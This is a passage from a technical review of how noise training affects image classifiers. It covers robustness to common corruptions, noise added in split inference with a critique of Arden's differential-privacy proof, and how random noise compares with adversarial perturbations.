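| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Zoom blur | 80.5 | 81.6 | 36.6 | 36.5 |
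| JPEG compression | 80.1 | 90.8 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 92.4 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

Noise training greatly improved accuracy on noise and sharply reduced it on fog and contrast. Results for blur were mixed, with a large gain only on glass blur. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on motion blur fell from 80.8% to 77.2%. The frequency account explains the results for noise, fog and contrast better than the differences between kinds of blur.

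The measured overall benefit of noise training depends on how errors are averaged. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised mean accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, but the mCE, here scaled by the clean-trained network's errors, improved only from 100 to 98.3. The error on fog rose from 10% to 28%. Because the clean-trained network made so few errors on fog, this becomes a near threefold increase after scaling, which offsets large gains on other corruptions.

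In a further experiment without noise in training, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues put a filter that removes high frequencies in front of a CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise and from 72.7% to 89.3% on Gaussian blur, but fell from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast. Reduced use of fine detail can thus produce the same kinds of gains and losses as noise training. The filter helped much less against shot noise than noise training did, so the network must also learn something else from noise training.

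Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption does not guarantee protection against it. In another test, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Accuracy on fog images fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. They suggest that low frequencies contain too much useful information for a network to ignore. Fog may also be hard to imitate because it forms a coherent haze, which random waves of the same strength do not. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog and contrast changes as harder to obtain than robustness to high-frequency damage.

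How much accuracy falls on fog and contrast depends on how training uses the noise. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, and accuracy fell by only 2 points on fog and not at all on contrast. Training on clean images encourages the network to keep using information that noise would hide, although fine-tuning may also have limited the drop.

### Noise in patches

Patch Gaussian adds noise to only part of each image, with the aim of keeping fine detail useful to the network. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, choose a random square, draw a noise level between zero and a maximum, and add Gaussian noise inside the square. The rest of the image stays sharp, so the network sees clean and noisy regions in the same example. With a very large square, the method becomes ordinary Gaussian noise.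 Very strong noise in a small square approaches Cutout, which blanks out part of the image and can improve accuracy on clean images.

In the table, mCE is scaled by the standard network's errors for CIFAR-10 and by AlexNet's for ImageNet:

| Network and data | Training | Clean accuracy | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Standard | 96.2% | 100 | 100 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 94.1% | 88.7 | 99.5 |
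| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 79.7 | 85.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Standard | 76.4% | 75.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Gaussian | 75.6% | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Standard | 78.6% | 67.5 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Gaussian | 78.7% | 65.8 | 67.8 |
| ResNet-200, ImageNet | Patch Gaussian | 78.7% | 60.4 | 63.4 |

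On CIFAR-10, training with noise over the whole image gave almost no net benefit on corruptions other than noise. Training with noise in patches reduced error on those other corruptions by 14% and slightly raised clean accuracy. The abstract claims that clean accuracy improves in general, but it fell by 0.4 points for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

Whole-image noise can also preserve clean accuracy. Rusak and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with such noise on half of each batch, and it had an mCE of 64 and a clean accuracy of 75.9%. Patch Gaussian had almost the same clean accuracy but a worse mCE of 71.4. Part of the difference may come from tuning, since Gontijo Lopes and colleagues accepted only settings that kept clean accuracy above a chosen minimum, and ranked those by robustness to Gaussian noise rather than by ImageNet-C scores to avoid fitting the test set.

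### Heavy-tailed noise

Sensors and transmission lines often produce occasional large spikes, which are very rare in Gaussian noise. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, replaced Gaussian training noise with a family of distributions that includes such spikes. Most alpha-stable distributions have no simple formula for their density, so one defines them through the average of exp(itz), where z is the noise and i is the imaginary unit. For symmetric noise centred on zero, this average is

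φ(t) = exp(−γ|t|^α)

The scale γ sets how wide the distribution is, and α sets how heavy its tails are. An α of 2 gives Gaussian noise, and an α of 1 gives Cauchy noise. Any α below 2 gives infinite variance, so σ cannot describe the noise level. With a γ of 0.05, half of all Cauchy draws are smaller than 0.05 in size, but about 6% exceed 0.5. When pixels are between 0 and 1, clipping turns many of those with large draws black or white, so Cauchy noise resembles light grain with some salt-and-pepper noise.

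Yuan and colleagues made ten noisy copies of each training set and kept the clean originals as well, so about 9% of the examples were clean. A second version, "multiple noise", combined six values of α from 0.9 to 2. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Training | Average | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Defocus blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
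| Clean | 60.5 | 49.1 | 33.4 | 66.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 65.3 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 64.7 |
| Cauchy noise | 68.9 | 75.6 | 66.6 | 69.4 |
| Multiple noise | 68.5 | 74.2 | 65.5 | 70.3 |

Cauchy noise's large advantage on impulse noise is unsurprising, since both contain similar spikes. Cauchy noise also brought gains on blur. It raised accuracy on defocus blur by 2.5 points, while Gaussian noise lowered it by 2.2. This is probably because Cauchy noise leaves many pixels nearly intact between the spikes, much as Patch Gaussian leaves whole regions intact, but the experiments did not test this explanation.

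The advantage was less consistent on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. Cauchy noise averaged 46.3%, against 45.6% for Gaussian noise and 51.5% for multiple noise. This network had only three units in each inner layer, so the result may not apply to larger ones. Yuan and colleagues also tested heartbeat recordings and hand movements, where heavy-tailed noise again did better on average, but those datasets had only 100 and 90 training examples. They chose the best γ for each α from several experiments. The datasets had only training and test sets, so this choice may have made the results better than they would be on new data.

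### Similarity to the test corruptions

The studies so far suggest that training protects against corruptions that resemble the training data. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, turned this idea into a measurement. They take a network trained without special alterations and use its last inner layer as a representation, h. For an image change t, such as blur or noise, they compute the average shift it causes:

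f(t) = E[h(t(x)) − h(x)]

They then draw many random training changes a and find the one closest to the average test corruption c:

d = minₐ ‖f(a) − E[f(c)]‖

The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. When networks were trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was close to zero. The minimum distance d also stayed small, but the distance between the average training change and the average test corruption grew steadily as that share fell and therefore predicted the error poorly. This agrees with the German Aerospace Center's finding that a noisy share of 5 to 10% provides most of the robustness.

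Mintun and colleagues combined nine simple image operations in all 512 possible ways, trained a network on each combination, and compared d with the error on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation was above 0.6, where 1 means d puts the networks in the same order as their errors. Brightness was one of the exceptions.

Some similarities between training and test corruptions are easy to overlook. Solarising an image, which inverts its bright pixels, can create bright specks and so protects against impulse noise. Overlaying shifted copies of an image produces an effect like motion blur and so protects against it. Leaving the test corruptions out of the training data therefore does not make them truly new to the network.

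Mintun and colleagues built new test sets from corruptions that are, by their measure, far from those in ImageNet-C. Training methods designed for robustness did much worse on these sets, though some still beat ordinary training. A method may therefore score well on ImageNet-C partly because its training images resemble the images in that test set.

Similarity between corruptions also helps explain why two studies that left out one corruption at a time seem to disagree. Geirhos and colleagues found 11 to 14% accuracy on the missing noise. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained on all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions except impulse noise and found 90.2% accuracy on impulse noise, compared with 54.3% after clean training. Their training data still contained shot and speckle noise, which are similar to impulse noise, and the noise was milder than in the first study. For fog, which is not closely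 similar to any other corruption in the set, the same procedure gave 90.6%, hardly more than the 90.0% from clean training.

In *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024) confirmed the limits of training on a single corruption. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with one corruption applied to a random half of each batch. Each corruption improved accuracy on images with that same corruption, but several reduced accuracy on clean images or on other corruptions. Zoom blur gave the best average over all the tests but reduced accuracy on clean and brightened images.

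Their alternative is to put random noise on the weights. A unit in the first layer computes a sum of inputs xᵢ times weights wᵢ. If noise changes each input by εᵢ, the sum becomes

Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ + εᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ(1 + εᵢ/xᵢ) xᵢ

for non-zero inputs. Changing the inputs thus has the same effect as multiplying the weights by suitable factors. Trinh and colleagues multiply every weight in the network by a random factor near 1 during training, without choosing an image corruption to imitate. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the error fell from 61.7% to 58.6% on ImageNet-C and from 61.6% to 58.7% on the new corruptions of Mintun and colleagues. The comparison network used dropout, which randomly switches off units. Clean error hardly changed, at 23.6% and 23.8%. The gain is modest, but it is almost the same on both test sets, so it doesn't seem to depend on a resemblance to ImageNet-C.

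### Larger networks and recent results

Most of these experiments used ResNets trained on at most 1.2 million images. Much larger training sets have since improved robustness more than noise did in those studies. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness across 17 test sets, and two surpassed people on average. But none came close to people on images with the fine detail filtered out, so these networks evidently still relied on high frequencies.

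DINOv3 (2025) also does far better on ImageNet-C than the noise-trained ResNet-50 of Rusak and colleagues. But it is a much larger model trained on much more data, so the comparison doesn't show how much noise training contributes to robustness.

Noise also helps less when training already includes broader image alterations. When Trinh and colleagues trained a small vision transformer with basic alterations, adding noise to the weights cut its ImageNet-C error from 66.9% to 55.6%. With stronger alterations, including blends of several images, the error was 44.7% without noise and 43.2% with it. In the 2026 experiments with interleaved noise, input noise also improved AugMix much less than it improved ordinary training.

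## Noise added to inner representations: the Arden system

In most of the experiments so far, noise represented accidental damage to an input. In split inference, the user's device adds noise on purpose to hide private details from the server that finishes the computation.

### Split inference

Split inference runs the first layers of a network on the user's device and the rest on a server. The device sends the server the representation from its last local layer instead of the original photograph or recording. The network is split because phones often lack the memory and battery to run a large one, and because companies may not want to give away a network that was expensive to train.

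Ji Wang and colleagues tested the Arden system from *Not Just Privacy* on an Android phone. With the split network, classifying 100 photographs of house numbers took 3.3 seconds and 1.3 joules, including communication. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, took 4.1 seconds and 2.8 joules when it ran entirely on the phone.

*Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of attack that can still recover the input from its representation. An attacker who knows the local layers can search for an input whose representation matches the one the device sent. An attacker with similar data can train a second network to turn representations back into images. Noise hinders both attacks, because many different inputs could have produced the same noisy representation, but it also makes the server's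 predictions less accurate.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about an input from the output of a random procedure. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring inputs x and x′ and any output S,

Pr[A(x) = S] ≤ e^ε Pr[A(x′) = S]

The server would have been almost as likely to receive the same data if the input had been x′. Smaller values of the privacy budget, ε, mean stronger privacy. The two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and about 3,000 when ε = 8.

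Arden treats two inputs as neighbours if they differ in a single data item. *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders* (Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues, 2022) uses the stricter local version of differential privacy, which covers any two inputs. In both versions, the server cannot weaken the guarantee by processing what it receives.

The standard way to achieve ε-differential privacy is the Laplace mechanism. It adds independent Laplace noise to every value, with scale

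b = Δ/ε

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the largest possible change in the representation between neighbouring inputs, summed over all its values.

### What the phone does

Arden prepares each input in five steps:

1. Set a fraction μ of the input's items to zero. The user can choose which items to blank, or the phone can pick them at random.
2. Run the first layers, up to a chosen layer.
3. If any value there is larger than B in size, scale the whole representation down until its largest value equals B.
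4. Add independent Laplace noise of scale b to every value.
5. Run any remaining local layers and send the result.

Wang and colleagues suggest taking the largest value in each training example's representation and setting B to the median of these values. They write b as B/σ, where σ is a privacy setting, so a larger σ means less noise.

The local layers come from a network trained on other data and stay fixed, so the server can simulate the phone and train its own layers on public data. The company can also improve the server's network later without changing anything on the phone.

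### The server's loss

The simpler version of the server's loss is the ordinary mixed loss, with the clean representation x in one term and its noisy copy x̃ in the other. Wang and colleagues point out that training cannot cover every possible draw of the noise, so the network may still fail on draws it has not seen. Their full loss therefore adds a third term:

λ J(x) + (1 − λ) [J(x̃) + J(x̃ + r)]

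The vector r is a worst-case perturbation, the change of length at most η that raises the loss the most. Finding it exactly is hard for a deep network, so Arden approximates the loss near x̃ by a straight line:

J(x̃ + r) ≈ J(x̃) + g · r

The vector g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noisy representation, not the weights. For a fixed length of r, the product g · r is largest when r points in the same direction as g, so

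r = η g / ‖g‖

and the loss rises by about η‖g‖. For example, if g = (3, 4) and η = 0.5, then ‖g‖ = 5, r = (0.3, 0.4), and the loss rises by about 2.5.

Each training step computes the clean and noisy losses, finds g by backpropagation, computes the loss at x̃ + r, and updates the weights using all three losses. The server's network therefore processes three versions of every example, and finding g takes an extra backward pass.

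The weights in Arden's full loss add up to 2 − λ instead of 1, so the clean loss, which has weight λ, gets λ/(2 − λ) of the total. At λ = 0.2, the other two losses have weights of 0.8 each and the clean loss gets only 11% of the total. At λ = 0.5 it gets a third. The same value of λ therefore puts more emphasis on noisy data in Arden than in an ordinary mixed loss.

### How much accuracy noisy training restored

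Wang and colleagues tested Arden on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. They also tested it on two kinds of phone data, typing patterns and accelerometer readings, from an app that predicts the user's mood. The noise scale b was 5 for MNIST, 2 for SVHN and 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and the phone blanked 5 or 10% of each image. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ten test runs:

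| Network and training | Test data | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Typing | Accelerometer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not split, clean training | Clean | 98.21 | 93.24 | 87.42 | 85.45 | 82.36 |
| Split, clean training | Clean | 97.44 | 91.18 | 83.18 | 84.09 | 81.44 |
| Split, clean training | Perturbed | 50.17 | 40.93 | 32.73 | 60.20 | 57.19 |
| Split, full noisy training | Perturbed | 98.16 | 90.02 | 79.52 | 83.55 | 80.05 |

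Noisy training recovered nearly all of the accuracy lost to the perturbation. The largest remaining loss was on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 7.9 points below that of the unsplit network. About half of that gap came from the fixed local layers and the rest from the perturbation.

The layer where the noise was added made little difference to accuracy. With noise at the input or after the first, second or third layer, accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 98.0% on MNIST and from 87.8% to 88.7% on SVHN. The comparison does not include the privacy budget for each layer, so it does not show which layer gives the best accuracy at a given level of privacy.

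The experiments also do not separate the effect of random noise from that of the worst-case term. Wang and colleagues compare clean training only with the full three-part loss and do not report results for the two-part loss. The closest evidence comes from varying η, because at η = 0 the worst-case term becomes a second copy of the random-noise term. When η was very small, the network had limited resistance to the noise, which suggests that the worst-case term helps, but random noise alone might still account for most of the recovery.

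### Settings and mismatched noise

Very large values of η also reduced accuracy. The worst-case term then dominated the loss, and training favored resistance to perturbations over correct classification. A small λ made this worse because it gives the worst-case term more weight. Wang and colleagues settled on η = 5, with λ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for the other datasets.

On MNIST, the worst-case perturbation, with an η of 5, is small compared with the random noise and matters because of its direction rather than its size. Laplace noise of scale 5 has a standard deviation of about 7 per value, so its total length over a representation of, say, 1,000 values is about 220.

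Users might choose a different noise strength from the one used in training. Accuracy usually peaked near the training strength and fell when the noise was much stronger, but in most cases it changed by less than 10%. Wang and colleagues attribute the unexpectedly low accuracy on unperturbed inputs to the small weight on clean examples, which the third loss term reduces further. This drop in accuracy is acceptable only if users cannot turn the noise off.

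### The gap in Arden's privacy proof

Arden's privacy guarantee is weaker than its theorem states. With noise at the last local layer and no blanking, the theorem gives ε = 2B/b. The proof derives this for a single number between −B and B, which can change by at most 2B, but then applies it to a whole representation.

For a representation with D values, the noise is independent for each value, so the probability ratios multiply. Each value can contribute a factor of up to e^(2B/b), and together they can reach e^(2BD/b). If neighbouring inputs can change every value by the full 2B, the correct budget is therefore

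ε = 2BD/b

which is D times the stated one. Blanking hardly helps. By Arden's own formula, randomly blanking 10% of the items lowers ε by at most about 0.1.

The reported accuracy shows that the error matters in practice. For MNIST, Arden's stated ε is 0.7, or about 0.75 before the reduction for blanking. The proof bounds the change by 2B without using the fact that neighbours differ in only one item, so if it were valid, it would cover any two images. Take one image of each digit, and let a be the average probability that the server names the digit correctly. Differential privacy requires each wrong answer to be at least e^(−ε) times as likely as the same answer is for the image where it is correct. Since the probabilities of all ten answers add up to 1,

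a ≤ 1/(1 + 9e^(−ε))

At ε = 0.75 this limits accuracy to about 19%, but Arden reached 98.16%, which is possible only if ε is at least about 6.2 for some pairs of images.

Counting only single-pixel changes reduces the problem but does not remove it. After three layers with 3-by-3 filters, for example, one pixel can affect a 7-by-7 patch in every channel, or 3,136 values if there are 64 channels. The true change may be well below the maximum, but a guarantee would require proving that smaller bound.

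The correct amount of noise would be far harder for the server to tolerate. Arden's stated budget for MNIST implies a B of about 1.9. With D = 1,000, keeping ε at 0.75 for any two images would require raising the noise scale from 5 to about 5,000, while the values themselves stay between −1.9 and 1.9. At a scale of 5, a network can average out the noise over many values. If two representations differ by 2B in every value, the summed difference is about 17 times the standard deviation of the summed noise. At a scale of 5,000, it is less than 2% of that standard deviation, and no training method could recover the label reliably. Arden's results therefore show robustness to a known amount of noise, but not that high accuracy is compatible with the stated privacy.

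### Published criticism and correct versions

Maheshwari and colleagues found the same error in two later text encoders, by Lyu and colleagues (2020) and Plant and colleagues (2021), though they do not discuss Arden. Both encoders limit every value to between 0 and 1 and use a sensitivity of 1, when it can be as large as D. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the reported budgets should be multiplied by D, which leaves "essentially void privacy guarantees".

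*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) identified a related error in ADePT, a system that rewrites text to protect privacy. ADePT limits the length of a representation to C and assumes a sensitivity of 2C, but the summed change can reach 2C√n for n values. For typical representations, this is 6 to 32 times the assumed sensitivity. A follow-up, *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning* (2022), confirmed the problem with simulated attacks. The privacy loss of a correct Laplace mechanism stayed within ε for up to 128 values, while ADePT's grew far beyond ε.

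Other systems correctly account for the number of values when calculating sensitivity. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (2023) keeps only the K largest values, limits each to C, and uses a sensitivity of 2KC. *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) also bases its Laplace scale on the summed change.

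Maheshwari and colleagues divide each representation by the sum of its absolute values. The absolute values then sum to 1, so the sensitivity is at most 2, however many values there are. The noise is still strong, since at ε = 8 its scale is 0.25, which is 25 times the average absolute value of 0.01 in a representation with 100 values. But they train the encoder along with the classifier, so the encoder can learn to concentrate useful information in a few large values.

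On a task that predicts whether a celebrity is smiling from 38 other attributes, their full method reached 84.8% accuracy, compared with 85.7% without privacy. An attacker's accuracy at predicting the person's sex fell from 81.3% to 65.5%. They searched privacy budgets between 8 and 20, which give much weaker guarantees than Arden's stated 0.7. *Representation Learning for High-Dimensional Data Collection under Local Differential Privacy* (2020) likewise trains the encoder to withstand correctly scaled Laplace noise by spreading the representations of different inputs far apart.

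According to *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), a survey that includes Arden, few systems use differential privacy at inference because a worst-case guarantee requires strong noise throughout the input, which harms the performance of networks that were not trained with it.

### Where to split the network

Maeng and colleagues avoid differential privacy for this reason and measure how hard it is to reconstruct the input. They add Gaussian noise of level σ to the representation and define the leakage as

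dFIL = tr(JᵀJ)/(dσ²)

J holds the derivatives of the representation with respect to the input, and d is the number of input values. The leakage is high when small changes in the input cause changes in the representation that are large relative to the noise. An attacker whose reconstructions are correct on average has a mean squared error of at least 1/dFIL.

Real attackers can do better by using what they know about images, for example by guessing the average image. Maeng and colleagues derive a second bound that accounts for such knowledge, but it depends on an estimate of how images are distributed. In one CIFAR-10 test, this estimate was poor and an attack did better than the bound allowed.

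They split a ResNet-18 at three depths and set the noise to reach the same leakage at each one. The adapted networks trained with a similar amount of noise. They also compressed the representation and used an extra loss term that favours a strong signal relative to the noise. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. Without splitting or noise, the network reached 92.7%:

| Split point | 1/dFIL | Noise added, no adaptation | Noise added, adapted network |
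|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 10.7 | 74.4 |
| Early | 100 | 10.1 | 58.0 |
| Middle | 10 | 22.1 | 91.4 |
| Middle | 100 | 12.9 | 84.3 |
| Late | 10 | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Late | 100 | 33.5 | 87.6 |

Splitting the network at a later layer gave much better accuracy at the same leakage, because early representations reveal more about the input and need more noise, but the phone has to do more of the computation. Arden's similar accuracies across layers do not contradict this, since they were not measured at equal privacy.

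The gains come from all three adaptations together, so noisy training may account for only part of them. The adaptations can also lower accuracy. In a test on film review sentiment, a language network with a late split had 90.3% accuracy under the weaker noise without adaptation, but 83.0% with it.

### Learning the noise instead

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, leave the network unchanged and look for noise that it already tolerates. They start with random Laplace noise, one number nᵢ for each value of the representation, and adjust these numbers by gradient descent on

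J(x + n) − α Σᵢ |nᵢ|

The first term keeps predictions accurate and the second rewards larger noise. They repeat this to collect 20 noise patterns. For each pattern, they save the best-fitting Laplace distribution and the order of the pattern's values from largest to smallest. For every new input, the phone picks one pattern, draws fresh numbers from its distribution, and arranges them in the saved order.

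Across six networks, Shredder lowered accuracy by an average of 1.58 points. It measures privacy by mutual information, or how much the representation reveals about the input on average. The reported average reduction in mutual information is 74.70%, but that is the value for one of the networks, and the six listed reductions average 72.1%.

Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that an average does not measure any individual user's protection. The saved order is another weakness. When thousands of random draws are sorted, the value at each rank hardly varies, so each pattern is close to a fixed offset. A server that learned the 20 patterns could try subtracting them. This predictability may also partly explain why the network still works without retraining.

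Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, train both the noise and the classifier. A small network on the phone computes a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and the phone sends

xᵢ′ = wᵢxᵢ + (1 − wᵢ)vᵢ

where vᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The noise enters at the input, not at an inner layer. Both networks train on the label loss plus a penalty of −Σᵢ ln(1 − wᵢ), which grows when the phone keeps more of the image. In smile detection, the phone learned to preserve the area around the mouth and to hide most of the rest.

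In one MNIST test, the server had to decide whether a digit was below five, while an attacker tried to identify the digit itself. When the server was 98% accurate, the attacker was right 48% of the time. With Cloak, an earlier method that uses the same noise distribution for every image, the attacker was right 97.8% of the time. An attacker who knew only whether the digit was below five would be right about 20% of the time, so the noisy images still revealed more than the task required. The test is fairly demanding, because Kariyappa and colleagues trained the attacker on noisy images.

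### Adapting a closed model

Noisy training of the server's network is impossible if nobody outside the company can change it. Okada and Nishio (2026), in *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, propose SALT, which places a small trainable network on the device between the fixed local layers and the noise. This adapter S computes a correction to the representation z, and the device sends

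z + S(z) + noise

The server runs its fixed layers, computes the label loss, and returns the gradient with respect to the representation it received. The device uses this gradient to update only the adapter, so the server still has to cooperate in training.

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy without SALT fell from about 89% with no noise to below 50% at a noise level of 1.1 and about 35% at 1.5. With SALT, accuracy was about 88% at a noise level of 1.0 and above 84% at 1.5. SALT trained only on noisy representations, so unlike Arden, it has no separate loss on clean examples.

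SALT could achieve this partly by making the representation larger, since the same noise then hides less of it. Arden limits the size of the values before adding noise, but SALT's loss has no term that penalizes large corrections. Okada and Nishio found that an attacker's reconstructions were equally poor with and without SALT. However, they trained the attacker only on noise-free representations and gave it no access to the adapter. Training the attacker on the noisy representations that SALT sends would be a stronger test.

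### Noisy representations for language models

With language models, the device can add noise to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text (tokens). In *Split-and-Denoise* (2023), the device computes the embeddings, adds noise and sends them to the server. It then removes some of the noise's effect from the server's result. The server's model doesn't need noisy training. DP-Forward, which the survey *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) describes, is closer to Arden because it adds noise to the embeddings during fine-tuning.

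*SpliTEE* (2026) divides a language model between a GPU and a protected area of the main processor, which keeps data hidden from the machine's owner. The protected side adds noise to the numbers it sends to the GPU and corrects the results. This works for linear layers because a layer with weights W turns an input x plus noise z into Wx + Wz, and the protected side can subtract Wz. The rest of the model receives nearly the original values, so it need not tolerate the noise.

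Longer prompts need more noise per token. In *SpliTEE*, which uses a Gaussian form of differential privacy, a budget of ε per token adds up to √n ε for n tokens. Keeping the total at 1 for a prompt of 100 tokens therefore requires a budget of 0.1 per token. The system also excludes the "down" projection layers from the scheme, because their sensitivity bound is so high that the necessary noise would greatly amplify rounding errors, even after the correction.

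## Random noise and worst-case perturbations

A network can classify almost every noisy copy of an image correctly and still fail when an attacker makes a far smaller change. Random noise spreads over all possible directions, while an attacker concentrates the whole change in a harmful direction. Training on random noise therefore gives little protection against attacks, unless the noise is much larger than the attack.

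### Long noise, short steps

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 changes each by about 0.1, so its length is about 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 39. But its component along any single direction chosen in advance has a standard deviation of only 0.1.

Suppose a network's score is a weighted sum of n input values whose weights all have size m. An attacker who changes every value by ε, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by εmn. If the changes have random signs instead, most of them cancel, and the score typically moves by only about εm√n. For the image above, the attacker's change has about 388 times the effect of random changes of the same size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this kind of sum to argue that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

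### From error rate to distance

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, connect the error rate under noise to the distance of the nearest error. Assume that a flat boundary separates the correct answers from the wrong ones, at distance d from the clean image. Noise causes an error when it moves the image more than d towards the boundary. That movement is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t. Solving for the distance gives

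d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the boundary is about 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is about 170 times as far away. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over all the values shifts each one by about a sixth of a grey level in an 8-bit image.

The distance to the boundary grows very slowly as the error rate falls. Even if only one noisy copy in a million causes an error, the boundary is just 0.48 away.

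Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues tested the relation on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps up the gradient of the loss while staying within a size limit. For most images, the distance they found was close to the flat-boundary prediction.

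Individual images can deviate from the formula. At σ = 0.08, one network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. For that error rate, the formula predicts a miniature poodle error at distance 0.246 from the photograph, but a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to produce any wrong class found a different error at 0.024.

Training with Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to attack in these experiments. It mainly raised the noise level the networks tolerated, whereas training on attacked images mainly raised the distance to the nearest error. Low error is also hard to achieve on new noisy images. A CIFAR-10 network trained at σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

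Noise-trained networks can fail even without an attacker. An Inception-v3 trained on noise had 57% accuracy on images with the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Its accuracy was 10% on the published versions of those images, which JPEG compression had altered almost invisibly.

Noise tests are still useful for exposing bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that later attacks had defeated, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. But the test isn't conclusive, because one network for handwritten digits became more resistant to small attacks without improving under noise.

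### Training on worst-case copies

Adversarial training replaces the noisy copies in the mixed loss with worst-case copies, much as Arden's extra loss term does for representations. Goodfellow and colleagues made these copies with the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Every value changes by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Like Arden's term, this method treats the loss as a straight line near the input. The training loss is

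½ J(x) + ½ J(x′)

which is the mixed loss with λ = 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues tried no other weight.

The experiment used handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.25. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 17.9%. Two control networks trained on random noise of the same size per pixel misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%, so random noise gave almost no protection.

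Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also found that training on random noise did not protect ImageNet classifiers against adversarial attacks. When attacks changed pixels by up to 16 grey levels out of 255, an ordinary Inception-v3 classified 36.7% of the attacked images correctly. Networks trained on random noise of similar size classified about 32% correctly, and one trained on attacked images classified 72.2% correctly.

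The size of the noise probably explains why Ford and colleagues saw a benefit and these two studies did not. Changing every pixel of a 784-pixel digit by 0.25 produces a perturbation with a total length of 7. Random changes of that size move the digit by only about 0.25 in any one direction, while an attack of the same length raises the loss with every pixel it changes. Training on noise should help mainly against attacks whose length is comparable to σ. Ford and colleagues used noise levels of up to 0.4 and searched for errors within a distance of 1.

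### The share of attacked images

Kurakin and colleagues used the split form of the mixed loss. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and weighted each of these 0.3, compared with 1 for each clean image. The clean images therefore had 16/(16 + 4.8) of the total weight, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.77.

They also varied the number of attacked images. The attack took a single step towards the class that the network considered least likely, and the table shows accuracy in percent for changes of up to 16 grey levels:

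| Attacked images per batch of 32 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.2 | 29.7 |
| 4 | 78.3 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| 16 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| 24 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 32 | 76.3 | 75.8 |

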